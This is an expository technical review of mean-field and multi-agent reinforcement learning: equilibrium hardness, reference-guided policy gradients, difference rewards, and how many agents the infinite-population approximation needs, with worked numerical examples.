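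These agents learned faster than independent ones, and often faster than a population that copied a single central learner. Some network updates are better than others by chance. A population produces many updates at a time and can spread the best, while a central learner produces only one.

However, Benjamin and Abate focused on coordination games, where agents gain by doing what others do. Copying a successful neighbour helps there, but on the two roads it could send everyone to the same road. They report that communication also raised returns in a game without this incentive, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that learning won't cycle.

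### Why no method works for every game

Guo and Laurière prove that a game without monotonicity still has at least one equilibrium whenever rewards and transition probabilities change continuously with the distribution. They also describe a way to search for an equilibrium directly, using an error function that combines the agents' possible gains from switching with the mismatch between the assumed and actual crowd. This error is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Gradient descent reduces it but can get stuck at a point where it is still positive, and the convergence proof requires a start close enough to an equilibrium.

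They tested this approach on a game with at least three equilibria, using 20 random starts around each of three of them. With starts very close to the chosen equilibrium, 65% to 75% of runs ended nearest to it. With starts spread over a region 20 times wider, this fell to 25% to 45%. Most of the other runs found a different equilibrium. The method can work without monotonicity, but the result depends heavily on the starting point.

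A better algorithm is unlikely to remove such limits for all games. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a mean-field game is PPAD-complete in general. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find.

The problem that defines the class involves a huge set of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given a point where a line starts, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. One must exist, because the line has to stop somewhere. But a short program can describe exponentially many points, so following the line could take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

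"Complete" means that a problem belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. A method that solved all mean-field games in polynomial time would therefore make every other PPAD problem solvable in polynomial time, including finding a Nash equilibrium in any two-player game. Polynomial time means that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists generally believe that no polynomial-time method exists for these problems, but they have not proved it.

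In games with a fixed number of steps, the problem is PPAD-complete even if the crowd does not affect movement and rewards depend linearly on the distribution. The two-road game fits this description but is easy to solve because it is monotone.

In stationary games, where the distribution of agents must stay constant over time, the problem is hard even without any strategic choice. Yardim and colleagues fix the agents' policy and look only for a distribution that the policy leaves unchanged. They show that such a game can encode a circuit with feedback loops. The share of agents in a state represents the value on a wire, and the transition probabilities make these values satisfy the circuit's rules. A stable distribution then gives a consistent set of values for the whole circuit, and finding such a set is PPAD-complete.

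The mean field therefore removes the number of agents from the calculation, but finding an equilibrium is still hard in general. Because a learning rule is an algorithm, no learning rule can get close to an equilibrium in polynomial time in every mean-field game unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. This worst-case result does not rule out fast learning in a particular game, especially one where crowding lowers rewards.

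## Can an engineering model of the ideal system state guide learning instead?

The designers of many engineered systems can roughly calculate a good overall state, even if they can't work out what each agent should do. In a data centre, a queueing model gives a good balance of work between servers. In a power grid, a power-flow model gives the cheapest way to share production among generators. Yang and Liu use such calculations to train cooperative agents in their method, Descent-Guided Policy Gradient (DG-PG). Mean-field guidance gives the learner the current state of the population. DG-PG also gives it a state to aim for, and doesn't require the agents to be exchangeable.

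### From a reference state to a learning signal

The system state $x$ is a list of quantities that the agents produce together, such as the load on each server. The reference $\tilde x$ is the list that the engineering model recommends. For servers with capacities $\mu_n$ and a total load $C$, Yang and Liu use

$$\tilde x_n = \frac{\mu_n}{\sum_m \mu_m}\, C,$$

which makes all servers equally busy. If two servers have 32 and 96 cores and the current jobs need 64, the reference loads are 16 and 48.

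The squared deviation measures how far the system is from the reference:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_n (x_n - \tilde x_n)^2.$$

Adding $d$ to the shared reward would give every agent the same number again, with no information about who caused the deviation. DG-PG instead takes the derivative of $d$ with respect to one agent's action. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial a^i} = \sum_n (x_n - \tilde x_n)\, z^i_n, \qquad z^i_n = \frac{\partial x_n}{\partial a^i}.$$

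Here $z^i_n$ is the load that agent $i$'s action adds to server $n$. For an agent that places one job, it equals the job's size on the chosen server and zero on the others. If the job needs 4 cores, the derivative is $4 \times 6 = 24$ when its server ends up 6 cores above the reference, and $4 \times (-5) = -20$ when the server ends up 5 cores below.

The update for agent $i$ combines this number with the ordinary return $R$:

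$$\big[(1-\alpha)\,R \;-\; \alpha\,(x - \tilde x)\cdot z^i\,\big]\;\nabla \log \pi^i(a^i \mid o^i).$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The second term makes an agent less likely to choose overloaded servers and more likely to choose underloaded ones. In MAPPO, the same weighted sum can replace the advantage, which changes a single line. The trained agents no longer need the reference.

The guidance term contains little cross-agent noise, because the other agents affect it only through the load on the chosen server. It also gives each agent its own signal at every step, so Bagnell and Ng's minimum number of trials doesn't apply. That minimum holds for learners that receive only a shared reward.

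Some of the noise disappears because the guidance covers only one step ahead. A job in Yang and Liu's simulation runs for about 20 steps, so its placement also affects later deviations. The full gradient of the average deviation would include these later effects, along with noise from what the other agents do in the meantime.

### Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

An older way to isolate one agent's contribution is the difference reward. It subtracts the reward that the team would have received if agent $i$ had taken some default action $c^i$:

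$$D^i = R(s, a) - R(s, (a^{-i}, c^i)).$$

Any change in an agent's action that raises $D^i$ raises the team's reward by the same amount, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on that action.

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) compared a shared reward with difference rewards for 168 agents that each pick one night a week to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors scores in proportion to $x e^{-x/6}$, which is highest at six visitors. When only one night counted, agents trained on the shared reward took 1,250 weeks to reach the best score, five times as long as agents trained on difference rewards. When all seven nights counted equally, they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. With difference rewards, the number of agents had little effect on performance.

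Calculating $D^i$ requires a known reward function or a simulator that can replay the step with a different action. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) avoids this requirement by using a central critic that estimates the return of every joint action. Its algorithm, COMA, introduced the counterfactual baseline that Kuba and colleagues later analysed. In StarCraft battles with five marines per side, COMA won 81% of games, while a version with an ordinary baseline won 71%. But Foerster and colleagues expected COMA's critic to be harder to train in large teams.

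*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) learns the reward function instead of the return, which is easier because the targets don't shift as the policies change. The paper also proves that difference rewards leave the average gradient unchanged, but the proof treats later states as unaffected by the agent's current action. If a robot clears an aisle and everyone earns more an hour later, the later difference rewards can miss that benefit.

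Many practical versions of these methods still carry noise that grows with $N$, because they extract each agent's signal from the shared return. Yang and Liu argue that this is true of all these methods, which is too strong. They list COMA's variance as growing in proportion to $N$, but the bound Kuba and colleagues proved for an exact critic contains no factor of $N$.

The guidance term is almost a difference reward. If an agent adds one unit to server $n$, removing that unit would lower the deviation $d$ by $(x_n - \tilde x_n) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. The constant has no effect on the average gradient, and the rest is the guidance term. DG-PG therefore measures each agent's contribution to a known formula, while COMA has to estimate each agent's contribution to the real return. The formula is much easier to evaluate, but it may reward behavior that doesn't improve the real return. *Collectives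 for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a similar conflict: in general, the agents' individual rewards cannot all be both perfectly aligned with the team's goal and free of the other agents' influence.

### How much quieter is the signal?

Yang and Liu measured the noise in a congestion game with a single step. There are as many resources as agents, with capacities $c_n$ between 0.5 and 1.5, and every agent places one unit of load on a resource of its choice. All agents receive the reward $-\sum_n x_n^2/c_n$. The policies are random and stay fixed, so the variance comes only from sampled actions. The exact gradient is also known, which makes the noise easier to isolate.

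The variance of the ordinary gradient rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, while the variance of the guidance term levelled off near 2 from 100 agents onwards.

A simple calculation reproduces both results. In a large game, the number of agents on each resource roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. The ordinary variance is then about $3.8N$, or 5,700 for 1,500 agents, and the guidance variance is about 2.1. The same calculation gives about 6.5 for a counterfactual baseline with exact rewards, for any number of agents. Much of the gap between 6.5 and 2.1 comes from a difference in units, because the reward changes about twice as fast as the deviation. In this game, a difference reward would therefore keep the noise from growing with the number of agents just as well as the engineering reference does.

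Yang and Liu did not compare against difference rewards in their larger experiments, although the simulators they used had known reward functions. That comparison would have been the most informative.

### Scheduling jobs and dispatching power

In the cloud scheduling task, $N$ agents place arriving jobs on $N$ servers of 12 types. The shared reward penalises queues and energy use. Job sizes vary widely, and the arrival rate rises and falls over time. The main comparison is Best-Fit, a central rule that puts each job on the busiest server with enough room.

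In the power dispatch task, $N$ generators with different costs and limits adjust their output every two seconds while wind power fluctuates. The reward penalises unnecessary generation costs and deviations from the grid's normal frequency. Yang and Liu compared DG-PG with a central greedy controller and with automatic generation control, the standard way to regulate frequency. The table gives average test rewards and, for DG-PG, standard deviations over training runs.

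| Agents | Cloud: DG-PG | Cloud: Best-Fit | Power: DG-PG | Power: better of the two controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −13.19 ± 0.14 | −12.15 | −13.99 ± 1.34 | −18.53 |
| 20 | −12.49 ± 0.10 | −11.58 | −14.49 ± 1.21 | −18.53 |
| 50 | −11.13 ± 0.03 | −10.88 | −14.35 ± 1.20 | −18.40 |
| 100 | −10.84 ± 0.02 | −10.77 | −16.30 ± 1.85 | −18.02 |
| 200 | −10.51 ± 0.11 | −10.58 | −14.72 ± 0.79 | −17.70 |
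| 500 | −10.52 ± 0.06 | −10.66 | −16.24 ± 1.05 | −18.10 |
| 1,000 | −10.36 ± 0.08 | −10.55 | −16.92 ± 1.01 | −18.11 |
| 1,500 | −10.41 ± 0.02 | −10.66 | −13.83 ± 0.81 | −18.15 |

In cloud scheduling, Best-Fit outperformed DG-PG with up to 100 agents, though its lead was about 9% with ten agents and under 1% with 100. DG-PG was ahead from 200 agents onwards, by at most 2.3%. Even a near-tie is a good result for agents that choose simultaneously, since Best-Fit places jobs one at a time and can take into account where the previous ones went. Random placement scored between −29 and −53.

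However, DG-PG's small lead in the larger systems may be partly an artefact. Yang and Liu saved the policy every five episodes and reported the version that scored highest on the test scenarios, which slightly favours the trained policies. In systems with 50 or more servers, agents choose only a group of similar servers, and a Best-Fit rule picks the server within that group. With 1,500 servers there are 75 groups of 20, so Best-Fit still makes many of the detailed decisions.

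DG-PG's lead in power dispatch is larger and holds at every size, though with 100 agents it is within one standard deviation of the training runs.

Training was fast in both tasks. The reward came within 10% of its final level after an average of 5.3 episodes in cloud scheduling and 7.3 in power dispatch, with no clear trend as the number of agents grew. In cloud scheduling with 1,500 agents, each episode was a single simulated run, and reaching this level took about 35 minutes on a laptop. These figures measure how quickly the reward levels off, which can also happen quickly with a poor policy.

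### Does guidance leave the optimum unchanged?

Yang and Liu prove that, under certain assumptions, adding guidance does not change the stationary points of the team's objective, which are the policies where its gradient is zero. The best policy is usually a stationary point, but so are other policies that no small change can improve. Even if the theorem holds, guidance could therefore lead the agents to a worse stationary point than they would have reached without it.

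The theorem requires an aligned reference, meaning that moving towards the reference from any other state improves the expected return. It also requires expressive policies, meaning that at least one agent's parameters can shift the system state in any direction.

Together these assumptions are strong enough that every stationary point must match the reference exactly in every state the agents visit. If the system is anywhere else, alignment means that some change of state would help, and expressiveness means that some change of policy would produce it, so the gradient can't be zero. But Yang and Liu also say that the reference need not be reachable, and it usually isn't when jobs can't be split, because the reference loads are fractions. The theorem then has no stationary points to preserve, and it gives no assurance about the policies that training finds. Expressiveness also fails once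 agents choose groups of servers, since they can no longer control each server's load.

Alignment is doubtful in cloud scheduling as well. Yang and Liu prove that moving towards the reference makes the load more even, but they have to assume that a more even load improves the reward, which doesn't include balance at all. Suppose two servers have 100 cores each, with energy efficiencies of 0.70 and 1.08, and the current jobs need 60 cores. The reference puts 30 on each, for an energy penalty proportional to

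$$\frac{30}{0.70} + \frac{30}{1.08} = 70.6.$$

Putting all 60 on the efficient server gives 55.6 and causes no queue. Moving from that allocation towards the reference raises the penalty by up to 27%. The simulated servers are 80–85% busy on average, which leaves less room for such savings and makes balance more useful. Still, Best-Fit, which packs jobs together, beat DG-PG in the smaller systems.

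The reference for power dispatch fits its task much better. When the grid is at the reference, the frequency is normal and generation costs are as low as possible, so both penalties are zero. This may be why DG-PG did better against its competitors there. But the reference also specifies a target output for each generator, which comes close to prescribing the agents' actions and gives them much more guidance than a general description of a good system state would.

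### What a weight of 0.9 means when the reference is wrong

Yang and Liu set $\alpha$ to 0.9 for power dispatch and for cloud scheduling with 100 or more agents. In smaller cloud systems they lowered it from 0.9 to 0.2 during training.

Suppose the best load for a server is 60% but the reference is 80%, and both the true cost and the guidance grow with the square of the distance from their targets. The combined gradient is zero at

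$$(1-\alpha) \times 60 + \alpha \times 80.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the load settles at 78%, and the loss is 81% of what it would be if the agents followed the reference alone. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the load settles at 64%, and the loss is 4% of that baseline. More training would not remove this error, because the agents have already reached the optimum of the combined objective.

*Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same trade-off for a single agent whose learned controller is mixed with a hand-designed one. Mixing reduces the policy's variance by a factor of $(1+\lambda)^2$, where $\lambda$ is the mixing strength, but can add a bias proportional to how far the hand-designed controller is from the best one.

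A fixed weight of 0.9 also doesn't stop the noise from growing. It multiplies the variance of the ordinary gradient by $0.1^2$, which leaves about 57 of the original 5,700 with 1,500 agents. That is a large reduction, but the remainder still grows in proportion to $N$. The lowest possible variance would require a weight of at least 0.9996 in this game, so the real reward would have almost no influence. Yang and Liu's theorem on training time assumes both a fixed weight and a variance that doesn't grow with $N$, and their own formulas don't allow both. (In the full experiments they also rescale and clip the guidance, so these figures don't carry over exactly.)

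In cloud scheduling with 50 agents, higher guidance weights sped up early learning but led to slightly worse final scores (−8.75 ± 0.21 at a weight of 0.2 and −9.04 ± 0.12 at 0.8). A slightly wrong reference would produce this pattern, but with three runs per weight the difference could be chance. Yang and Liu do not report a run with guidance alone (a weight of 1), which would show how much the agents learn from the real reward.

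Where no trustworthy model exists, the guide can be learned instead. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a central policy that chooses the agents' actions one after another, and keeps it close to what the separate agents can carry out. Across 43 tasks, this method consistently outperformed strong methods that combine central training with separate execution. A learned guide doesn't inherit errors from an engineering model, but it has to learn from the reward.

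### Why did IPPO and MAPPO fall behind here?

In cloud scheduling, IPPO and MAPPO performed about as well as DG-PG with two agents but not with ten. The gap was already wide with five agents, where IPPO scored −23.0 and MAPPO −21.6, against −11.0 for DG-PG. Yet in the swarm experiments of Cui and colleagues, which had 200 identical agents, both usually performed about as well as mean-field guidance. If the number of agents were the main problem, IPPO and MAPPO should have fallen further behind in the swarm experiments than in cloud scheduling.

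Yang and Liu's tuning runs also suggest that noise between agents was not the only problem. They first tried neural networks in about 20 runs with two or five agents, and none learned a competitive policy. The policy settled early on a poor action when there were many updates per episode, and the critic did not learn to predict returns when there were few. In one version, the policy hardly changed even with two agents, which create little noise for each other. Yang and Liu therefore used simple linear models for all three methods in this comparison.

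The following explanations are conjectures, since no experiment has compared the two kinds of task directly.

Parameter sharing may have helped the swarms more than it helped Yang and Liu's agents. With shared weights, the team's gradient is the sum of the agents' gradients (*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, 2026), and in a flock these mostly point the same way. Yang and Liu's agents also share a network, but the right choice depends on job size and the state of every server, so experience from one situation may be of little use in another.

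The tasks also require different kinds of coordination. A flock succeeds when all agents do the same thing, whereas job dispatchers have to avoid picking the same server at the same time. An agent that learns to prefer a good server makes that server worse for the others.

Rewards in cloud scheduling also arrive late and depend heavily on chance. A badly placed job may cause a queue many steps later, and a burst of arrivals can lengthen queues whatever the agents do. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in methods like MAPPO, poor credit assignment makes advantage estimates noisy, which slows learning. The one-step guidance signal avoids the delay and most of the randomness, so it could help a lot even if cross-agent noise were small.

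Differences between agents are probably the least likely cause of what limited the performance of IPPO and MAPPO. The dispatchers seem to differ only in their identity labels and the jobs they receive, while the lasting differences are between servers. Yang and Liu left out mean-field methods because these assume identical agents, but a distribution over server types and loads might have worked here. Making all servers and jobs identical, with everything else unchanged, would show whether differences among them limited the two methods. Keeping those differences but making arrivals steady and jobs short would test the effect of delay and randomness.

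## How many agents are needed before the reduction can be trusted?

DG-PG trains agents at the actual population size, whereas mean-field methods derive their guarantees from an infinite population. Applying the infinite-population solution to $N$ real agents introduces a finite-population error, which shrinks as $N$ grows at a rate that depends on the task. Ten agents are enough for some tasks, but one constructed game needs more than a million.

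### What an infinite population hides

If a policy sends each robot to a charging point with probability one half, exactly half of an infinite population goes there. With 200 robots, the share typically differs from one half by 3.5 percentage points, and with ten robots by 16 points.

Each agent also has more influence in a small population. In the earlier example with the average reward, an agent that switches from $-1$ to $+1$ raises its own reward by $2/N$, which is 1 with two agents, 0.02 with 100, and 0 in an infinite population. This influence is of order $1/N$, so it usually shrinks faster as $N$ grows than the random imbalance, which is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$.

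Small teams also often need their members to do different things, and agents that share one policy cannot agree in advance on who does what. Suppose $N$ agents must split evenly between two sites, and the loss is the distance of the first site's share from one half. Cui and colleagues point out that even spreading requires agents to act at random if they share a policy, so each agent tosses a coin. Two agents land at the same site half the time and then lose 0.5, for an average loss of 0.25. A biased coin would be worse, because the average loss is

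$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p^2 + (1-p)^2\big)$$

when each agent picks the first site with probability $p$. Telling one agent to go to each site would lose nothing.

For larger even populations, the average loss from coin tosses is

$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{N}{N/2}\,2^{-N} \approx \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 100 agents this is about 0.04, and it takes about 1,600 agents to bring it below 0.01.

The average loss depends heavily on the shape of the loss function. If the loss were the squared distance from one half, its average would be $1/(4N)$, or 0.0025 with 100 agents. The drivers on the two roads, who also have a quadratic cost function, lost only 0.00125 by tossing coins when there were 200 of them. The rate $1/\sqrt{N}$ applies when the reward has a sharp peak at the target, which many rewards lack.

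Agents can correct an uneven split if they can see it and move again. When two agents are at the same site, each can toss another coin, and they separate with probability one half. After five tosses the average loss falls to 0.016. If 100 agents have split 54 to 46, each of the 54 can move with probability 4/54. On average four of them move, with a standard deviation of 1.9, which roughly halves the typical error.

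Agents following a precomputed list of policies cannot make such corrections, because the list is computed for an infinite population, where the split is already perfect. In theory, Dec-POMFPPO's agents lose nothing when they stop receiving the distribution, but that theory assumes an infinite population. A small team may need to keep observing the distribution after training.

Identity labels would also solve the problem, since robot 1 could learn to go to the first site and robot 2 to the second, but the agents would no longer be exchangeable. In their work on major and minor agents, Cui and colleagues consider it plausible that mean-field solutions remain optimal when policies are allowed to differ between agents, but note that general results are still limited.

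### A jump at exactly one half

All these errors shrink as the population grows, provided that rewards and movements change continuously with the distribution. If either one jumps, the errors may not shrink, as in the majority vote. Cui and colleagues give a similar counterexample with two states.

Suppose each robot starts at A or B with equal probability, and the team's reward is 1 if at least half the robots are at A and 0 otherwise. The infinite population has exactly half its robots at A, so the model predicts a reward of 1. A real team falls just short of half almost as often as it reaches half.

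| Agents | Average loss when splitting between two sites | Average reward with the jump (model predicts 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.623 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.540 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.513 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.504 |

As the team grows, the splitting loss falls towards zero, but the prediction error for the reward with the jump rises from 0.25 towards 0.5, so no finite team size makes that error small.

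A designer can avoid the problem by smoothing the jump in the reward. If the reward rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the share at A goes from 45% to 50%, the model still predicts 1, and the error is 0.32 with 100 robots but 0.04 with 10,000. A steeper slope would require more robots for the same accuracy. A designer who can control the robots' starting positions can instead leave a safety margin. If each robot starts at A with probability 51%, at least half of them start there 62% of the time with 100 robots and 98% of the time with 10,000.

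### How errors grow from step to step

A task with many time steps can magnify a small imbalance. Yardim and colleagues, who proved that solving mean-field games is PPAD-complete in general, also calculated how many agents the approximation needs. They bound the exploitability when all $N$ agents follow the mean-field equilibrium in a game of $H$ steps.

Their bound depends on a number $L$, the largest factor by which one step can multiply a difference between two population distributions. If $e_t$ is the average distance between the real and the predicted distribution at time $t$, then

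$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The first term carries over the old error, and the second adds the new sampling error from the agents' latest random moves. The constant $c$ is proportional to the number of states. If the initial error is one round of sampling error, it can grow by a factor of $1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{10}$ in ten steps.

| Amplification per step, $L$ | Error limit after 10 steps, relative to the start | Increase in $N$ needed to offset it |
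|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 11 times | 121 times |
| 2 | 2,047 times | 4.2 million times |

If $L$ is below 1, old errors fade and the total error stops growing. If $L = 1$, they persist and add up, and if $L$ is above 1, they grow exponentially.

The bound on exploitability is of order

$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{1-L^H}{1-L},$$

which becomes $H^3/\sqrt{N}$ when $L = 1$. The extra factors of $H$ appear because an error in the distribution can also divert the agent's own path, and because losses of reward add up over the steps. If the crowd has no effect on how agents move, $L$ is at most 1, so this assumption, which many convergence proofs also make, rules out exponential growth.

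Even in that favourable case the guarantee is weak. Suppose a game has five states, ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the crowd does not affect movement, and the reward changes by at most 0.02 when 1% of the agents move. The constants that Yardim and colleagues derive then limit an agent's gain to about $860/\sqrt{N}$. With 200 agents this limit is 61, although no agent can earn more than 10 in the whole game. Guaranteeing that no agent can gain more than 1 would take about 740,000 agents.

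The actual error is probably much smaller, because the proof assumes the worst case at every step. For example, if 200 agents are spread evenly over five states, the absolute sampling errors in the five fractions add up to about 0.11 on average, while the proof allows for 0.44.

### A game that a million agents cannot follow

Exponential growth is not just an artefact of the proof. Yardim and colleagues constructed a game with six states and two actions in which it really happens. Two of the states are called Left and Right. The other four record which side an agent is on and whether it chose A or B. Each agent starts at Left or Right with equal probability, and the game then repeats a round of two steps:

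1. Every agent chooses A or B and moves to the state that records its side and its choice.
2. Every agent receives a reward that depends on its choice and on how many agents are on each side.
3. Every agent is sent to Left or Right at random, whichever side it was on. If the share of agents on the left is $x$, the probability of Left is $\tfrac{1}{2} + 8\,(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$, cut off at 0 and 1.

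The last rule amplifies any majority. With 51% of the agents on the left, each agent goes left next time with probability 58%. With 56.25% or more on the left, all of them do, and they stay together forever. The agents' choices of A or B have no effect on which side they go to.

If an agent chooses A, the main part of its reward is the share of agents on its own side divided by the share on the larger side. If it chooses B, the share on the opposite side is divided by the share on the larger side instead. In an infinite population the sides stay exactly equal, so this part of the reward is 1 for either choice. A small bonus for the less common choice then makes choosing A and B with equal probability the only equilibrium.

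In a finite population, the first random assignment leaves one side slightly larger. With a million agents, the typical imbalance is 0.05 percentage points, or about 500 agents too many on one side. The next table follows the typical starting imbalance for populations of different sizes, ignoring the small amount of new noise in later rounds.

| Agents | Distance from an even split at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 4 rounds |
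|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 4 | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 0.4 | 3.2 | 25.6 | 50 |

A distance of 50 points means that all agents are on the same side. A million agents typically split about 76 to 24 after three rounds and are all on the same side after four rounds, or eight time steps. The exact time depends on the size of the first imbalance. By this calculation, the probability that all agents are on the same side is about 80% after four rounds and 98% after five. The proof gives a much looser upper bound of about 28 rounds on the average time.

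Once all agents are on the same side, choosing A earns a reward of 1 and choosing B earns 0, because the other side is empty. Agents that follow the mean-field equilibrium still choose A or B with equal probability, so their average reward is one half. An agent that always chooses A therefore earns about one half more per round, and its total gain grows in proportion to the length of the game.

Adding agents delays the collapse very little. Delaying it by one more round takes 64 times as many agents, because the imbalance grows eightfold per round but shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Keeping a typical imbalance below 6.25 points for ten rounds would take about $7 \times 10^{19}$ agents. Yardim and colleagues prove more generally that either the number of agents grows exponentially with the number of steps, or exploitability grows in proportion to the number of steps.

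The finite game is easy to play well. If all agents always choose A, none can gain much by switching once they are all together. But the mean-field solution prepares agents for an even split that almost never lasts.

A similar result holds for games without a fixed end, with discount factor $\gamma$. If no step amplifies deviations, the exploitability is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many agents halve the limit. In a variant of the six-state game, Yardim and colleagues prove that it can be at least of order

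$$N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$$

when $\gamma$ is above about 0.71. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it takes about 96 times as many agents to halve this quantity. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ times as many.

The game was built to produce an extreme factor of 8 per round, but amplification is a realistic concern wherever agents follow the majority. A small imbalance would grow if robots joined the busiest aisle and shrink if they gently avoided crowds.

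### From 10 to 2,000 agents

The mean-field approximation has performed much better in experiments than the worst-case bounds imply. In February 2026, Yang tested it on the game in which agents choose among five resources that become less valuable as they fill up. Yang trained a policy on the infinite-population model, then ran it with 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 agents, with the agents choosing one at a time.

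Over 100 simulations, the standard deviation of the average reward fell from 0.016 with 10 agents to 0.001 with 2,000. The distance between the predicted and actual distributions fell from 0.019 with 50 agents to 0.003 with 2,000. If both shrank as $1/\sqrt{N}$, the standard deviation would fall by a factor of 14 and the distance by a factor of 6.3. They fell by factors of 16 and 6.3.

The number of agents that chose simultaneously had little effect on the prediction error. With 500 agents, the error was 0.007 when 1, 5, 10 or 25 of them chose at each step, and 0.009 when all of them did.

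These errors are so small that they are probably averages over the five resources, not sums. Suppose 500 agents choose independently between the two best resources with probabilities of 62.5% and 37.5%, as in the equilibrium for simultaneous choices. The absolute errors in the two shares then add up to 0.035 on average. Dividing by five gives 0.007, which is close to the reported figure. The rate of decline is the same either way.

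Yang's theorem predicts the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate, but it does not explain these results for agents that choose one at a time. Like the bound of Yardim and colleagues, it depends on an amplification factor $\alpha$, which must be below 1. This factor is an average over acting and idle agents, and an idle agent that stays where it is contributes 1. If one of 100 agents acts at each step, $\alpha$ is therefore at least 0.99. The error bound contains the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is then at least 100 and grows in proportion to $N$, so the bound gets worse as the population grows.

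A simpler explanation for the measured rate is that the randomness in many separate choices partly cancels out, as it does when robots move between zones.

The sweep shows that the infinite-population model predicts this game well even with a few dozen agents, but not that the policy is good for a small population, because the spread between runs doesn't measure how much better another policy could do. The task is also easier because the agents choose one at a time, so each can see where the earlier ones went and identical agents can split up.

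If ten agents had to choose simultaneously, the best shared policy would earn an average of about 1.10, while assigning five, three and two agents to the three best resources would earn 1.165. The gap of about 0.06 is four times the spread that Yang measured with ten agents.

### Training and transferring smaller swarms

Cui and colleagues trained Dec-POMFPPO from scratch with 25, 50, 100 and 150 agents on the problem of flocking on a torus. Training succeeded at every size, with results comparable to those of larger swarms, whether they described the distribution with reference points or with boxes.

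Success with 25 agents is impressive given how few neighbours each would see. If the agents were placed uniformly at random on the torus, each would have on average only 1.2 others within its viewing distance, compared with about ten in a swarm of 200, and about 30% would see nobody. As the agents move, they keep meeting new neighbours, which probably lets them align anyway.

In the second test, Cui and colleagues took the best of three policies trained with 200 agents for each of their six problems, ran it with other numbers of agents, and averaged the return over 50 episodes. The return changed with population size in small swarms but quickly approached a limit as the swarm grew. On the torus, the flocking behaviour learned with 200 agents also carried over to swarms of 25, 50 and 100.

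Measures of alignment need care when the number of agents varies, because the average heading arrow has a length of about $0.89/\sqrt{N}$ when $N$ agents face in random directions. This length is 0.06 with 200 agents but 0.18 with 25, so a small flock looks slightly aligned even if it has learned nothing. The effect is too small to account for a well-aligned flock, but it matters when alignment is weak.

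Flocking and gathering are also favourable tasks for small swarms, because all the agents need to do the same thing. Sharing a policy lost 0.25 for the two agents that had to pick different sites, but it loses nothing when two agents have to face the same way. M3FPPO also did well with 20 minor agents on the parcel task, which involves more varied behaviour, but agents in that task see their own positions and can act differently because they are in different places. None of these experiments used a task in which agents in identical situations had to take different roles.

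### Why training can stay smooth with few agents

The guarantees weaken in small populations because they compare a finite population with an infinite one. But Dec-POMFPPO, the algorithm from Cui and colleagues, trains on a finite swarm, so training with 25 agents improves the return of 25 agents, however inaccurate the infinite model is.

The reduction to one learner also does not require a large population. If the agents are exchangeable, the current fractions and the chosen lower-level policy determine the probability of every possible next set of fractions, whether there are 25 agents or 25,000. The upper-level policy therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, as long as it receives the full distribution. Many agents are needed only to make the next distribution predictable.

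A small population adds noise, but often not much. In the earlier example of the central draw, where the gradient estimate has a mean of 2, its standard deviation is 2.8 for an infinite population, 2.9 with 200 agents, 3.4 with 25, and about 7 with two. Most of the noise comes from the learner's own exploration, which doesn't depend on $N$.

Learning can be stable even when the infinite model describes the team poorly, and it can also converge to a poor result. If two agents have to split between two sites but learn one shared probability, they should converge to a coin toss, with an average reward of $-0.25$. More training won't help, and repeated runs will give the same result, although assigning each agent to a different site would give a reward of 0.

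### Testing a policy at the real population size

The worst-case bounds are too loose to give a minimum number of agents for a real system, but a simulator can measure most of what matters. The most useful quantity to measure is the amplification factor. A practitioner can start a very large simulated population from two distributions that differ by one percentage point, run the same policy on both, and record the distance between them at each step. If the distance shrinks, random imbalances will fade. If it grows by a factor $L$ per step, an initial imbalance in a population of $N$ agents reaches a harmful size $d$ after about

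$$\frac{\ln(2d\sqrt{N})}{\ln L}$$

steps. With 200 robots, $L = 1.2$ and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, this takes about six steps. With 20,000 robots it takes about 18. New imbalances arise at every step, so the real times will be somewhat shorter. It is worth repeating the test from several starting points, because a system can be stable for most distributions and unstable near one of them.

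A second test is to run a fixed policy at several population sizes. Each time the population quadruples, the gap between the predicted and actual distributions should roughly halve. If it doesn't, the system may have a threshold like the jump at one half, or common noise may be affecting it, which Carmona and Laurière note can keep agents correlated even in an infinite population. Adding agents won't remove either problem. Shifting the starting distribution slightly to each side of a suspected threshold will show whether the reward jumps there.

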